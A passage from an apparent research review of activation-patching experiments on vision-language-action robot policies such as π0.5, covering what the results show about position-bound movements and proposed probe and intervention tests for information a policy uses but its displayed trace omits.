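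Researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17 of π0.5's action expert in 1,968 runs, and the robot completed task B in only 2.6% of them. Excluding near-ties, its actions were closer to those of task A than task B 99.6% of the time. The figure was 96.4% for OpenVLA-OFT but only 57.0% for GR00T and 52.1% for SmolVLA. Random changes of the same size gave chance-level results, so disruption alone doesn't explain the effect in π0.5.

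The researchers repeated the experiment on a real arm with two tasks, placing a soft toy in a bowl and stacking blocks. Injected activations made the arm do the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, while random changes did so in one of 48. In all 50 runs where the object was 10 to 15 cm from its position in the recording, the arm still went to the old position. They conclude that the policies learn movements tied to absolute positions in the workspace.

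The choice of layers limits what this experiment can establish. The action expert in π0.5 has 18 layers, so if the numbering starts at 0, layers 16 and 17 are the last two. Little computation remains after them, so overwriting them at every action position comes close to playing back the recorded movement. On the real arm, the researchers also reused the random noise from the recording, which makes the result even closer to playback. Playing back the movement would send the arm to the old position regardless of how the policy had originally found the object.

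Without injected activations, the same policy went to the object's new position, which is direct evidence that it normally used the object's location, at least over this distance. The researchers have other grounds for their view, including benchmark results in which moving objects slightly cut π0.5's success rate to 38% at best. Injecting the activations into an early layer of the action expert would be a more informative test, because the later layers could still use the current image.

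With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6.0% of runs on the Goal tasks. When the researchers replaced its backbone activations with those recorded under the correct instruction, success rose to 80.0%. In four of the five VLAs, changing the activations only at the instruction's positions could also restore the goal, while random changes and changes taken from the wrong task could not. These activations therefore carry information that the rest of the policy can use to choose its task.

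### Looking for what a displayed explanation omits

A written trace or list of objects shows only what the designer chose to expose. Researchers can use probes and interventions on activations to search the rest of the network for a bypass. The four VLA studies do not compare activations with a displayed trace or object selection, but their methods could be adapted to do so.

An experimenter could show a policy that writes a trace a scene with a cup and a plate, and let it write "move to the cup". They would then keep those words fixed and replace the activations at the instruction's positions with activations recorded when the instruction named the plate. If the arm goes to the plate, the goal has reached the action without passing through the words. Repeating the replacement with activations from another run about the cup would show how much of the change comes from the disruption itself.

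The activations at the trace's own words need a separate test, because in a transformer they can also contain information from the earlier image and instruction. The activations at the word "cup" could therefore carry the cup's exact location, or even the plate's, to the action. To check this, the experimenter could keep the words and replace only their activations with those from a run in which the policy wrote exactly the same words about a different scene. Any change in the movement would then come from information that a reader of the trace cannot see.

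In SIR, the gripper's vector is the obvious place to look for information about the door, because the gripper's image crop may show part of it. An experimenter could train a probe to predict the door's position from that vector in runs where SIR leaves out the door. If the probe succeeds, the formula from Buurmeijer and colleagues can hold its reading constant while somebody moves the door. If the policy was using this information, the arm should then stop following the door, provided the choice of objects and their scores are also held fixed. As a control, the experimenter could make a random change of equal size to the same vector.

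A positive result from such a test would be strong evidence against the displayed explanation, even if the label on the activations were imprecise. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the policy might store the door's position in a form that a linear probe can't decode, or keep a second copy elsewhere. An SAE might also miss the position if it lies in the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct.
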